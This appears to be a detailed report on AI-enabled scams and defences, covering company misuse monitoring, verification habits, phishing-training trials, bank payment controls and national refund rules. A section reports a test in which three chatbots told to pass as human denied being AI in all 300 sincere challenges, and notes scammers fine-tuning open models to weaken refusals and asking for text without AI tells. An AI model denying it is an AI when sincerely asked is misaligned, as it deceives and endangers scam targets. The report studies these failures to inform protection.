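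Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams and fraud among its seven categories. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that nearly all the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that none of the fraud cases involved its more powerful Fable or Mythos models. Scammers may not need the strongest models, though price, safeguards or the models' recent release could also explain their absence.

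Reports like these collect cases that investigators caught, so they can't show how common the misuse is. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them, but only OpenAI has the data behind that estimate. Even if it is right, ChatGPT could still cause more harm than it prevents, because a scammer can send the result of one request to thousands of people, whereas someone who pastes in a suspicious text usually protects only one person.

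### Requests that look harmless

Most of the scammers' requests that OpenAI found in 2025 were for simple tasks such as translation. Suppose a scammer asks a model to translate "I thought about you on my walk today" into friendly Spanish. No classifier could tell from that sentence alone whether the user is a scammer or someone writing to their partner. Refusing such requests would frustrate legitimate users and do nothing about fraud in general.

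The company therefore has to look at the whole account. Translating affectionate messages to 60 people, under five names and in four languages, is much more suspicious than translating any one of them. An operation can hide this pattern by spreading its work over many accounts or several AI companies. OpenAI notes that the groups it investigates may use different models for different parts of their work, which leaves each company with fewer clues.

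Account-level monitoring also raises a privacy problem that on-device detection avoids. To find a scam worker who is courting 60 people, the company also has to analyse the conversations of legitimate users who write love letters, translate for relatives or work as novelists. Automated summaries reduce how much of these conversations a human investigator reads, but the company still processes the text on its own servers.

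A ban may only delay a determined group. OpenAI found that large scam centres often tried to start again after a ban and changed some of their behaviour to avoid detection. Some Cambodian groups also adapted to suspicious recipients by asking ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

### Asking a model whether it is human

An AI company could also train its models to admit that they are AI when someone sincerely asks. Gressel and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 would do this when given the instructions to pass as a person that they had written for the agent in their WhatsApp trial. They gave each model five questions or challenges. One was "Are you a bot?" In another, they told the model that deceiving people with AI was unethical and that it should admit to being an AI.

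The researchers asked each model each question 20 times, in separate sessions, and none of the 300 answers disclosed that the writer was an AI. With no disclosures in 100 attempts, each model's true disclosure rate on questions like these is probably below 3%. The result matches the trial, in which one participant asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

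The test used only five questions and one set of instructions, so a different approach might have got an honest answer. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released several newer generations. These may not all answer as the three did, since when Squire had ten newer models play a dishonest seller, their behaviour ranged from complete refusal to regular cooperation.

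Gressel and colleagues conclude that developers should enforce AI disclosure. This is difficult partly because people have good reasons to ask a model to play a human, for instance in a novel, a game or a training exercise for bank staff. The model usually can't tell whether the person it is talking to knows it is an AI. A developer could require disclosure whenever someone seems to be asking sincerely whether they are talking to an AI. This would occasionally disrupt a story, but it would make automated romance scams much harder to sustain.

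It would make little difference to scam workers who only copy and paste from ChatGPT. If Joan asks Mark whether he is a machine, the worker playing Mark can truthfully say no and keep using ChatGPT to write his messages.

### Models that nobody monitors

None of this screening applies to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A scam operation can run a copy on its own computers. The developer doesn't see the prompts, has no account to ban and can't withdraw the copy. The operation can also train the model further to weaken its refusals, or remove any instruction to disclose that it is an AI.

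The low costs estimated in *Cheap Date?* make running a local copy of an open model attractive. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and scam managers fear surveillance through Chinese models. Running the copy offline would ease that fear, since it would send no data out.

In a case outside fraud, OpenAI reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later requests suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and described wider operations that used locally run models. OpenAI doesn't report that any of the scam networks it identified switched to locally run models, and running a capable model takes equipment and skill that a small group may lack.

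Screening by AI companies is therefore likely to work best against groups that find a commercial chatbot more convenient than running their own model. A group that switches to a downloaded model still has to reach people through a phone or a messaging platform, where users can report its accounts. A detector on the recipient's phone can also analyse the group's messages, whichever model wrote them.

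## Which verification habits protect people, and do training and warnings help?

Detectors analyse what a scammer writes or says, so better wording can defeat them, whereas verification checks whether the claim is true. If a caller says that a bank has just stopped a suspicious payment, the bank's records will show whether it did, however persuasive the caller is. Out-of-band verification means checking a claim through a separate channel that the person making it did not supply. It works the same way whether the caller is a person, a chatbot or a cloned voice, and it doesn't depend on an earlier victim having reported the scam. But it requires an independent record and a way to reach it without the scammer's help.

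### A bank call from first claim to independent check

Suppose Amir's phone rings and shows the number of his bank, Northgate. The caller says she is Claire from the fraud team. She knows his name and the last four digits of his card, and she says someone is trying to send £4,800 from his account. When Amir asks how he can be sure who she is, she tells him to compare the number on his screen with the one on the back of his card, and they match. She then says the bank will text him a code, and asks him to read it out so she can cancel the payment. The text arrives in the same thread as Northgate's earlier messages.

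Amir says he would rather ring back. Claire warns him that the money will be gone by then. She adds that staff at his branch may be involved, so if anyone asks, he should say he is paying a builder. He hangs up without reading out the code. His banking app shows no £4,800 payment and, in a feature some banks now offer, no call in progress from Northgate. He then rings the number on his card. The agent finds no fraud case, but finds an attempt to log in to his account ten minutes earlier and blocks it.

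| Evidence | Where it came from | Could a scammer produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate's number on the screen | The caller's phone system | Yes, by faking the caller ID |
| Last four digits of the card | The caller | Yes, from leaked data |
| Text message with a code | Northgate, automatically | Yes, by trying to log in |
| No such payment or call in the app | Northgate's records | Only by controlling the device or the app |
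| No fraud case, according to the agent | Northgate's records | Only by diverting Amir's call |

The number Amir dialled was the same as the one on the screen, but only dialling it connected him to the bank. If Claire had been genuine, the bank's agent would have found her case and continued with it after a delay of only a few minutes.

### How each habit can fail

Calling back fails if the scammer supplies the number. In the FTC's October 2024 case, the victim called to ask about a suspicious email but used the phone number in it. A number from a search result can be fake too. On some landlines, a scammer can stay on the line after the victim hangs up, play a dialling tone and answer the "new" call, so it is safer to use another phone. An employee who gets an email with a supplier's new bank details should ring a number from an old contract instead of replying, because a criminal who has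 taken over the supplier's email account would receive the reply.

The bank's app is a good way to check claims about an account, provided the user opens it directly and not through a link. It is less reliable if a scammer has talked the user into installing screen-sharing or remote-control software, and it can't show whether the recipient of a payment is honest.

A code word agreed in advance helps protect against cloned voices. Software can copy a grandchild's voice from a short recording, but the recording doesn't contain a word that the family has never used online. The person who answers the call should ask for the word and never say it first. This can fail if someone forgets the word in a panic, the family has stored it in a chat account that the scammer has hijacked, or a supposed lawyer takes over the call because the grandchild is "too upset to talk". In those cases, ringing the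 grandchild's usual number is a better check. A video call is weaker because scam workers already use face-swapping software for brief "verification" calls.

A second person can help because the scammer hasn't spent weeks winning that person's trust, but the victim first has to tell someone. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) cites research in which older people were reluctant to accept their families' help and sometimes deliberately withheld information. The second person may also be fooled, especially if the scammer has supplied a "colleague" or an online group of happy investors.

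Waiting before paying removes the time pressure created by the scammer's deadline, and banks can also impose a delay. Delays work best against fake emergencies. Romance-baiting scams already take weeks, so another day achieves little unless the person uses it to check what they have been told.

Scammers can undermine several of these habits at once by teaching the victim to distrust outsiders. If Amir had believed what Claire said about the branch staff, he might have lied to the agent who could have helped him. The best protection against this is a rule, made in advance, to stop and call someone if anyone asks for secrecy or for a lie to the bank.

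In the simulations by Yuan and colleagues, the language models playing the targets also used several of these habits. This shows that models can reproduce standard advice, but it is not evidence that frightened people follow it.

### Asking whether the other party is an AI

Asking "Are you an AI?" is a weak test because a model can falsely answer no. Gressel and colleagues got their model to do this with a one-sentence instruction. A truthful answer isn't much more useful, since many scammers are human and many legitimate companies use chatbots for customer service.

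A harder challenge might be to ask the other party to turn sideways on a video call, pass a hand across their face, answer a trick question or describe something happening nearby. This can expose a crude fake, so a failure is a good reason to end the call. Passing is much weaker evidence that the caller is genuine, because the tricks stop working as the software improves and a scam operation can have a worker step in whenever a challenge arrives. Honest people can also fail these tests, particularly if they are old, hard of hearing or using a poor connection.

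Some researchers have proposed digital credentials that would let people prove they are human without giving their names. If each person could get only one, a scammer would find it harder to run thousands of automated accounts. But scam workers are human and could get credentials too, and criminals could buy or rent other people's, as they already do with identity documents. A credential also would not show whether the person behind the account is telling the truth, which is what the target needs to know.

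### When there is no record to check

Amir could check Claire's story because Northgate keeps records. Joan can't do the same with Mark, because no institution can confirm or deny that he is a tennis player with an uncle who trades gold. His photographs, profile and the phone number he answers all come from him. The cautious buyers in Squire's simulation mistakenly relied on this kind of evidence when they accepted an invented phone number as proof that the seller was traceable.

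Even if Joan confirmed Mark's identity, she would still have to find out whether the trading platform holds real investments and whether she can get her money back. Mark could be scamming her under his real name or under the stolen identity of a real person with a clean record. He could also be an honest victim of the same fake platform.

Some of those claims can be checked against independent records. Joan can look up the trading company in the financial regulator's register and ring the number listed there, since scammers sometimes copy the name and registration number of a genuine firm. If the company isn't authorised, she should not pay. If it is, she still has to confirm that the app and the bank account belong to it. The £260 she withdrew doesn't show that the company is authorised or that the app and account are its own.

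For romance scams, a rule about money is more practical than investigating the person. Someone who never sends money to a person they have met only online, and never invests on that person's advice, doesn't have to decide whether the person is genuine. The rule will occasionally disappoint an honest friend, but it doesn't depend on the victim's ability to spot a lie after weeks of affection.

### Does training change what people do?

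A good check protects only the people who use it. Suppose 1,000 customers get a call like Amir's, 400 of them ring the number on their card, and this check is right 99% of the time. It protects 396 of them. Making the check perfect would protect only four more, but persuading another 100 customers to use it as it is would protect 99 more.

The largest trials of training took place in workplaces and measured clicks on simulated phishing emails, so they are only indirect evidence about phone or romance scams. Most tested embedded training, in which an employer sends these emails and shows a page of advice to anyone who clicks.

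In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation divided them into five groups and sent everyone one test email a month. Employees in four groups saw different kinds of training if they clicked, while the control group saw only an error page.

On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once. The researchers found no significant link between clicking and how recently someone had completed the compulsory annual security course.

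The headline of UC San Diego's own summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, is slightly too strong, because the embedded training did reduce clicks. But the 1.7-point reduction covers the whole programme, including employees who never clicked and so never saw any advice. Those who did see it mostly ignored it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%.

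Interactive exercises may work better than static pages of text. Among employees assigned interactive exercises, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking in a later phishing test than those who had completed none. Among employees assigned static pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Neither comparison was randomised, because employees chose whether to finish the training, and only those who clicked repeatedly could complete several sessions.

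Earlier workplace studies also found little benefit from training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training did not make them more resilient, and could make them more susceptible. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training led to small improvements, according to the summary by Ho, Mirian and colleagues. But it worked no better than emails warning of consequences for failing a future test, so much of the benefit may come from the reminder.

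Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined 17 test campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that addressed emotions or mental shortcuts, or clearly explained how to report an email, largely removed this effect. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the data can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click.

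Relying on employees to report phishing was more promising than relying on them to resist it. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with a manageable workload, and that employees kept reporting over long periods. An organisation can therefore benefit from a few alert employees even if training barely changes the others.

### Games and practice scams

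Other trials taught people about scams in general. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) tested a game based on inoculation theory, which holds that people can build resistance to manipulation by meeting a weakened form of it and learning how to refute it. They randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play the game for about 15 minutes, spend about 10 minutes on ordinary scam-awareness videos and tips, or play an unrelated game. Everyone then judged five scams and five genuine offers in interactive mock-ups.

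ShieldUp! players improved more at recognising scams than either other group. Roy and colleagues call the effect moderate compared with the unrelated game, and it was still present 21 days later. Both forms of teaching also made people more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback, but this had faded by the follow-up. The researchers recontacted only the two taught groups, so the later results have no untrained comparison group.

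Practising with a simulated scammer gave more mixed results. Deng and colleagues randomly assigned 144 older adults in China to chat with an AI scammer, to advise an AI victim, to read a scam conversation, or to read only the learning materials that all four groups received. Those who chatted with the scammer or advised the victim identified the warning signs in new cases significantly better than the materials-only group.

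About a month later, the groups no longer differed significantly. The follow-up analysis covered only 84 people, with as few as 17 in a group, so it could have missed a moderate lasting benefit. The tests also contained no harmless conversations, so they can't show whether the training made people more suspicious of those too.

*ImmuniFraug* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared a simulated scam with official reading material among 846 Chinese undergraduates. The simulation group scored higher on a fraud-awareness test, but the standardised difference was only 0.15, which means the average student in that group would outscore about 56% of the reading group. The reported averages, 35.06 and 34.73, differ by 0.33 points, while the study's statistical model estimates a gap of 0.86, so at least one of the averages is probably a misprint. The students may have had little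 left to learn, since 92% had already received anti-fraud education.

None of these trials measured whether participants later lost less money, or whether they hung up and called back when a caller claimed to be from their bank. Having people rehearse that one action might work better than teaching them to recognise a long list of tricks, but the trials did not test this.

### Warnings during a conversation

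Unlike training given weeks earlier, a warning reaches people when they need it. In the *SCRIPTMIND* experiment, 98 participants listened to a simulated call from a fake prosecutor and rated their suspicion at five stages. One group received no warnings, another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and the third saw an AI's prediction of the caller's next words at every stage.

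| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning, at stage 4 | Prediction at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A fake criminal case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. The listener's alleged involvement | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. A "recorded investigation" | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| 4. Request for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. Summons for questioning | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The researchers' conclusion that a single warning has little effect is stronger than the stage averages support. They base it on the lack of a significant difference between the group that received one warning and the group that received none. But the warning came only at stage 4, and from then on the group that received it was almost as suspicious as the one that saw predictions throughout. The three groups differed significantly only at the last two stages (p = 0.039 and 0.024), and neither difference would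 remain significant after a strict correction for testing five stages.

The participants knew in advance that the call might be a scam, and all of them heard a fraudulent one. The experiment therefore can't show whether the warnings would also have made them distrust a real prosecutor, or whether greater suspicion would have made them hang up.

A warning could also require a response. One version of *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment on manipulative AI chatbots, blocked the conversation until the participant typed a reply to the warning. In a scam, this would at least interrupt the pressure on the victim, but a scammer on the phone could tell them what to type.

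### Why confidence is not protection

Adnan and colleagues ran two user studies alongside their detector. In the first, 100 people judged 12 conversations without help and said what they would do if faced with pressure, secrecy or an urgent payment. Of these, 83 chose to pause and verify through an official or known channel, and 17 chose something riskier, such as paying quickly.

The cautious group was no better at spotting scams. It judged 61.4% of the conversations correctly, compared with 62.3% for the risky group. This comparison is rough because the risky group had only 17 people, but it fits the idea that verifying is a separate habit from detecting. A person who is poor at recognising scams can still be safe if they always check before paying.

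In the second study, 45 people used the detector. After its 270 scam warnings, participants chose a safe action 86.7% of the time. When they disagreed with a warning, they did so only 66.7% of the time, and in 21.2% of those cases they continued the conversation until the warnings grew more obvious. The detector also gave people more time, because it recognised the scam before they did in 69% of the cases where they correctly recognised one. However, participants made these choices in a test, with no money at stake and no scammer arguing against the warning.

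Participants' average confidence in their own judgement rose from 3.42 to 4.33 out of 5 after using the system, and their trust in AI safety advice rose from 3.89 to 4.60. Adnan and colleagues themselves doubt that these gains are real. The study had no control group, participants gave their ratings immediately after a guided session, and no participant's rating fell on any of the four questions. Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

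Even a real increase in people's confidence could be harmless, helpful or dangerous, depending on whether their judgement has improved as much. Someone who feels sure they can recognise a fake bank call may not ring the bank to check. The ImmuniFraug students rated their ability to detect deception at 4.34 out of 5 after a simulation that barely raised their test scores. In the trial by Deng and colleagues, practice improved test scores without significantly changing confidence.

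### Does this advice blame the victim?

Advice to verify can shift responsibility from companies to the people they are supposed to protect. A scammer chooses the moment, rehearses the script and can try thousands of people, while each target has to check correctly every time, sometimes when ill, grieving or afraid for a grandchild. Banks, phone companies and platforms have more information and can change their systems for everyone at once. If they treat a failure to check as carelessness, victims may feel too ashamed to report the crime. Deng and colleagues list stigma among the reasons many victims already don't report.

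The workplace trials strengthen this objection. Over eight months, more than half of a hospital system's staff clicked on at least one test email, and training barely changed that. Even with good advice, an organisation will fail if it depends on nobody making a mistake.

On the other hand, the target is sometimes the only honest person who knows what is happening. No company had all of Joan's conversation with Mark, and a relative who asked the right question in week five might have saved her £15,000. Withholding useful advice until companies improve their systems would leave people like her less protected. Giving the advice doesn't imply that someone who fails to follow it is at fault or should bear the loss.

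Companies can do much of the verification themselves. A bank can show in its app whether it is calling, quickly answer calls to the number on its cards, and promise never to ask customers to move money to a "safe account". It can also stop making genuine calls that begin by asking for a date of birth and a security answer, because those calls teach customers to do what Claire wanted Amir to do.

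## Can a payment be stopped once the victim is persuaded?

By week six, Joan trusts Mark and wants to send him £15,000. Her bank has no access to their chat, but it has other evidence. Mark's team can keep rewording its messages, but it makes nothing until the money reaches an account it can empty, and Joan has to send it through her bank.

The bank has to act before the money leaves. Most British transfers travel over the Faster Payments system and arrive almost at once. In the first year of the UK's refund rules, the firms that had sent the money recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). ("APP" stands for authorised push payment.)

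### What a bank can check

The simplest check is for Joan's bank to ask the recipient's bank whether the name she entered matches the account number. In the UK this is called Confirmation of Payee, and the largest banking groups introduced it from 2020. It would expose a "trading company" account that really belongs to a student. But Mark can tell Joan to enter the student's name because he is "our payments agent", or warn her that the check often fails. A match confirms who holds the account but doesn't show that the person is honest. Frontier Economics thinks much of the check's effect on fraud probably came before 2023, but didn't measure that effect.

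Banks also score each payment for risk by comparing it with the customer's history. A transfer of £15,000 to a new recipient, from someone who rarely sends more than £100, gets a high score, especially if the customer has just raised their payment limit. A scammer can lower the score by having the victim start with small payments to the same account or split a large one. Frontier Economics found some evidence that the number of payments per British scam rose in 2025.

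A coached victim can't change the evidence the receiving bank has. Suppose the student's account normally receives wages of £900 a month. One afternoon £15,000 arrives from a stranger, and £14,900 leaves four minutes later. This pattern is typical of a mule account, one that receives or passes on stolen money, and the bank can freeze the account. Banks also learn of mule accounts from victims and from decoys who pose as victims. In a Singapore trial, police gave banks the details of accounts linked to scams, and for each one the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*, which describes the trial, doesn't report how many innocent account holders the banks flagged.

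If a payment looks risky, the bank can question the customer. British firms told Frontier Economics that specialist staff talk to customers directly to "break the spell". But the scammer can coach the customer on what to answer, as Claire did when she told Amir to say he was paying a builder. Asking Joan which company she is investing with is therefore better than asking "Are you sure?", because the bank can look the company up in the regulator's register.

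Holding a payment gives the bank and the customer more time to recognise a scam. Since October 2024, UK law has let banks delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Singapore's major retail banks impose a cooling period when a customer raises a transfer limit or changes contact details, and since October 2025 they have blocked or held transfers that would drain a large balance. But a scammer who has spent six weeks persuading a victim can wait four more days, and can falsely warn the victim in advance that banks delay such payments to stop customers investing elsewhere.

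A phone can also warn its owner about the circumstances of a payment. In 2025, Google began testing a warning that appears when someone opens a British banking app while sharing their screen and talking to a number that isn't in their contacts. The user can end the call with one tap or must wait 30 seconds to continue. The warning could have interrupted Claire's call to Amir if she had asked him to share his screen. A caller could avoid it by having the victim save the number first or use a second device. Joan would get no warning, because she and Mark only exchange messages.

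Singapore's major retail banks have introduced the feature that Amir used, an app notification that shows when the bank itself is calling.

### Honest payments that get stopped

In the year after the refund rules began, scams took about £116 of every £1 million that people sent over Faster Payments. Suppose a bank's checks held 80% of the scam money and only 0.1% of the legitimate money. For every £1 million sent, the bank would hold about £93 of scam money and £1,000 of legitimate money, so about 92% of the money held would be legitimate.

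The real proportion is unknown. British firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable data on their false-positive rates, how often they held payments or how many legitimate payments they delayed. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before", while another said it now stopped fewer genuine payments than it had at first. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received relatively few complaints about delays, but this is weak reassurance because someone whose transfer arrives a day late may not complain to an ombudsman.

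The harm from delaying a payment also varies widely. A late transfer to a friend hardly matters, but a late payroll or house purchase can affect many people. Freezing a whole account is worse. One consumer organisation described a woman who could barely leave home and relied on online banking.

Too many warnings may also stop people reading them. One company gave examples of online payments that took customers through six to 16 screens.

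### Did the UK's refund rules reduce fraud?

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most consumers who are tricked into making a transfer. The sending firm normally pays within five business days and recovers half from the receiving firm. It can deduct up to £100 and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000. Before this, a firm generally paid nothing when one of its accounts was used to receive the stolen money, so the rule gave firms a new reason to look for these "mule" accounts.

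Frontier Economics estimates that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in April to December 2023, which amounts to £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent. The fall was far too large to be chance, but its cause isn't established, because the rules applied to every firm at the same time and there were no firms without them to compare against.

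The best evidence that the rules contributed is that fraud fell most at the firms with the worst records. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by no more than 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. The firms with the worst records stood to pay the most, so they had the strongest incentive to reduce fraud. However, they also had the most room to improve, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one anyway.

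Interviews provide some support. One firm that had never joined the earlier voluntary refund scheme said the new liability led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then added new scoring models, payment holds, clearer name-matching messages and checks on incoming money. Its losses were about half the forecast, but the firm made that forecast itself. Because it added all these controls at the same time, its results can't show which ones worked.

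UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) seems to contradict the evaluation, mostly because the two date losses differently. In the report, losses rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, as Seers reported for Reuters. UK Finance counts a loss when a firm closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim made the payment, and includes only scams reported within six months. One set of cases suggests that victims of investment fraud take 18 months on average to report it, so many claims from 2025 probably concern payments made before the rules began. When Frontier Economics used claim dates and left out investment scams, the two sets of figures broadly agreed.

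This also means we can infer little from the £73 million about scams like Joan's, which victims are slow to recognise. The 22% rise in reported losses in the first half of 2026 is also inconclusive, because the rules were only starting eighteen months earlier, in the second half of 2024.

Some fraud may have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Between 2023 and 2025, consumers' losses on international transfers rose from £21 million to £60 million, and losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. The cryptocurrency losses had been growing since early 2023, so the rules can't have caused all of that increase.

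Displacement largely determines whether the policy paid for itself. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics adds £18 million for scams that victims haven't reported yet. If the rules also caused the whole £39 million rise in international losses, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. The evaluators still think the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rules.

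### How four sets of rules divide responsibility

| | Main measure | Who pays when a scam succeeds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Refunds of up to £85,000 | Sending and receiving firms, half each | In force since October 2024 |
| Singapore | Police can restrict a likely victim's accounts | The restriction power provides no refund | In force since July 2025 |
| Australia | Banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms must act against scams | Firms that break the rules may owe penalties and damages | Most duties start on 31 March 2027 |
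| EU | Name checks, and refunds when a scammer poses as the victim's bank | The bank, which may recover money from a platform | Name checks in force in the euro area; refund rules not yet in force |

The UK rules give payment firms a direct financial reason to stop each scam. In the rules' first 18 months, firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money in eligible claims, according to the PSR (2026). Frontier Economics counts nearly all confirmed losses, including many that the rules exclude, and puts the share refunded at 65%, up from 54% before the rules. The share ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because they record claims differently.

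In Singapore, police can order banks to suspend a person's transfers, cash machine access and credit if the person won't believe they are being scammed. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) notes that police consider whether the person has already paid the scammer and is still in contact. An order lasts 30 days, and police can renew it up to five times, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*.

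Singapore's scam losses fell by about S$90 million between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the police had issued only 18 orders by 30 June 2026. Each order would have had to save about S$5 million on average to explain that fall, so other causes must account for nearly all of it. One possible cause is three operations in which police and banks texted more than 9,180 victims. The police say these operations averted over S$99.5 million in losses, but they had no comparison group of similar victims who weren't texted.

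Australia's Scams Prevention Framework will spread responsibility more widely by requiring banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams, according to *Scams Prevention Framework* by ASIC, the banks' regulator. Penalties can reach A$50 million per breach, and victims will be able to sue for damages. Draft rules from May 2026 also proposed automatic refunds for verified losses under A$3,000, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Australian Financial Complaints Authority will hear scam complaints against all three kinds of company from March 2027. There are no results yet. Because the framework rewards firms for having good systems, a bank that follows the rules might owe nothing to a victim whom a British bank would have to refund.

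Banks in the euro area have had to offer free name checks on transfers since October 2025. The following month, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that would make a bank refund customers who paid a scammer posing as that bank, provided they report the fraud to the police and the bank. An online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate the bank. These refund rules take effect only after formal adoption and a long transition period. They would help Amir if he had paid Claire, but they would not help Joan, because Mark never claimed to be from her bank.

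### Does a refund make people careless?

Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people who know someone else will cover a loss may take less care to avoid it. British firms can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning. They rejected only about 3% of claims on this ground. The low rate isn't good evidence that customers are careful, because firms say the standard is very hard to apply. Most of the larger firms used it in fewer than 1% of cases or not at all, while one firm used it to reject 28% of claims by value.

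Public awareness is better evidence on whether refunds make people careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rules, so the rules can't have made the rest careless, though this could change as more people learn of them. Customers might also invent scams to claim refunds, but firms confirmed this in only 0.5% of claims by value, though a few suspect there is more. A refund also doesn't undo all the harm. About half of the victims in the same survey said they now trusted other people less.

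Companies can also be careless with other people's money. Before the rules, if a bank failed to notice a mule account, the victim or the victim's bank bore the loss. In the UK, others still bear the loss when platforms and phone companies fail to notice a scam.

### Should the police override a customer's choice?

The case for Singapore's orders is that a deceived person isn't choosing freely. Joan wants to invest £15,000, not give it to a gang, and a temporary restriction protects what she wants. But adults are entitled to take foolish risks with their own savings, and the police may be wrong about a particular relationship or investment. The orders also restrict ordinary spending. Ten of the first 12 people under an order asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police approved the requests, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection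 from Scams Act 2025* (2026).

A narrower order could block transfers to new recipients but still allow bill payments. The ministry decided not to prioritise this option because the banks said it would require significant changes to their systems. Even the full order doesn't always last long enough. Two of the first 12 orders ended only because they had reached the maximum number of extensions.

### Should platforms and telecoms firms share the losses?

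Banks argue that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere, since most UK cases start on online platforms or phone networks. UK Finance says that only the banking sector reimburses victims and that this isn't stopping fraud. It has an interest in sharing the cost, but a platform that pays nothing for a successful scam does have less reason to spend money on preventing one.

It is hard to decide who should pay and how much. In Joan's case, neither the phone company nor the chat app's operator had enough of the conversation to recognise a scam. If each had to pay a fixed share, both might block large numbers of honest strangers to avoid the risk. It is easier to justify making a company pay for a specific failure, such as leaving a scam advertisement online after a bank has reported it. The EU's provisional agreement takes this approach, though it wouldn't cover scams in private messages that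 nobody reports. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims.

### Payments outside these controls

A scammer can avoid many of these checks by adding a step. Suppose Mark asks Joan to open an account in her own name at a genuine cryptocurrency exchange, transfer £15,000 to it, buy coins with the money and send them to an address he provides. The name matches and the account isn't a mule account. The theft happens in the second transfer, which her bank doesn't handle.

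The UK refund rules generally exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and to accounts that the customer controls. Firms disagree about what "control" means when a scammer has dictated every step, and the ombudsman has sometimes sided with the customer. The rules also exclude international transfers and transfers between accounts at the same bank. Losses on both have risen, according to the consumer group Which? (2026).

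Some banks now limit payments to exchanges, which protects people like Joan but also obstructs lawful investors and businesses. The Digital Economy Council of Australia's *DECA SPF Submission* (2026) argues that the new duties on Australian banks would entrench "debanking", in which banks refuse to serve such businesses.

Exchanges can apply their own checks, such as holding a new customer's first withdrawal or blocking addresses that investigators have linked to scams. Singapore's recorded cryptocurrency losses, which exclude bank transfers to fake cryptocurrency platforms, fell by 43% to S$65.5 million in the first half of 2026. The police say only that their tracing team and public education "may have made an impact".

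Other scammers ask for things a courier can carry. Singapore police recorded at least 131 cases in 2025 in which victims handed over gold bars, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). When a victim buys gold from a reputable dealer, the payment goes to an honest business and passes the name check. Victims have also handed over cash, luxury watches, and bank cards with their PINs.

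Gift cards are even quicker, because the victim only has to read out the codes. In one Singapore scam, employees who thought they were helping their boss bought the cards in convenience stores.

Once the victim is persuaded, the last person who could stop the payment may be a bank teller, a jeweller or a shop assistant. Singapore's police now work with banks and precious-metal dealers to train their staff. A teller can ask why a customer wants £15,000 in cash, but the scammer can prepare the customer for that question.

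## Can automated decoy victims disrupt scams?

A bank can block the account Mark gave Joan only if it has reason to distrust that account, which often means an earlier victim has lost money. A decoy can provide the same warning without a loss. It poses as a victim, keeps the scammer talking until they say where to send the money, and passes the details to someone who can act on them. This practice, known as scambaiting, also aims to use up time or money that the scammer would otherwise spend on real targets.

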